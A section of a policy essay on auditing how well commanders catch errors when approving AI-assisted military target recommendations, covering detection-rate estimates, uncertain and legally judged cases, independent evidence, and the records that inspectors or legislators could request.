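### Why the truth about a target is hard to establish

The worked audit assumed that the auditors could tell whether each decision was right. In war they often can't.

A military doesn't strike the targets it rejects, so the auditors might be unable to tell that 14 of the 20 rejections were right. But even if all 20 were right, the commander caught only 20 errors and missed about 59, so her detection rate is at most about 25%. Allowing for the small sample, it is at most about 48%. Auditors can therefore show from the approvals alone that a reviewer is missing most errors.

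Damage assessment after a strike may confirm that the right building collapsed but not who was inside. Suppose the auditors can't reach a verdict on 40 of the 200 approvals and find six of the other 160 wrong. If all 40 were sound, 3% of the approvals were wrong. If none were, 23% were wrong, and the reviewer's detection rate falls from 19% to 3%. If the auditors drop the 40, they assume that those cases resemble the rest, but targets with little evidence before the strike may also have little evidence after it. The auditors should publish the number of undecided cases alongside the number of wrong ones.

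The records also need a definition of "wrong." The law of war generally judges a commander on the information reasonably available to her at the time, so an attack on a misidentified building can be lawful and still be a mistake. If only two of the six wrong approvals were unreasonable given what she could have known, the estimated number of missed errors falls from 59 to about 20 under the legal standard. An audit should report both figures, because the legal standard is suitable for deciding whether to blame her, but the count of all mistaken approvals is the right one for deciding whether her approval protects civilians.

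Some decisions have no factual answer. Whether a military gain justifies an expected number of civilian deaths is a matter of judgment, and reasonable officers may disagree. A panel could decide such cases separately and report how often its members split. Its members shouldn't know how many people died, because knowing would make it hard to judge the decision as it looked beforehand.

Auditors who use the same database as the commander will repeat its mistakes, as the reviewers of the Minab school apparently did. If half of the wrong approvals looked fine in the original files, an audit based on those files would find only six of the 12 errors in its sample. The commander would actually have missed about 119 errors, and her detection rate would be about 11% instead of 19%. Auditors therefore need newer imagery, public maps, business listings and, where possible, reports from people on the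 ground.

### What an inspector or legislature could ask for

Outsiders could learn how well the reviews work without reading the secret target files. An inspector with a security clearance could supervise an audit and publish only the totals. A statement such as "Reviewers caught between 10% and 39% of the errors" reveals no target, source or method, and a military worried about revealing its pace could publish the figure a year late. The work is also manageable. If each approval took four hours to re-decide, four people could re-decide 200 in five weeks.

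An override rate can be informative only if the records behind it are kept. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* that in October 2026 senior members of two House committees sought a closed-door briefing on how the White House retains documents related to AI. A legislature could ask the same of a targeting headquarters. Nobody can later tell what a commander overrode without the original recommendation, so the legislature should ask for each recommendation as she saw it, along with the software version, any warnings on the screen, and every change that staff made before the file reached her.

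*Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, November 2026) sets out what legislators should ask defence officials about AI targeting and the protection of civilians. On human review, the most useful question would be how many approvals the military has re-examined with new evidence, and how many of those were wrong. Officials could answer in a closed session with two numbers and a description of how they chose the sample. If they don't have those numbers, they don't know how many wrong targets their reviewers catch, whatever the override rate is.
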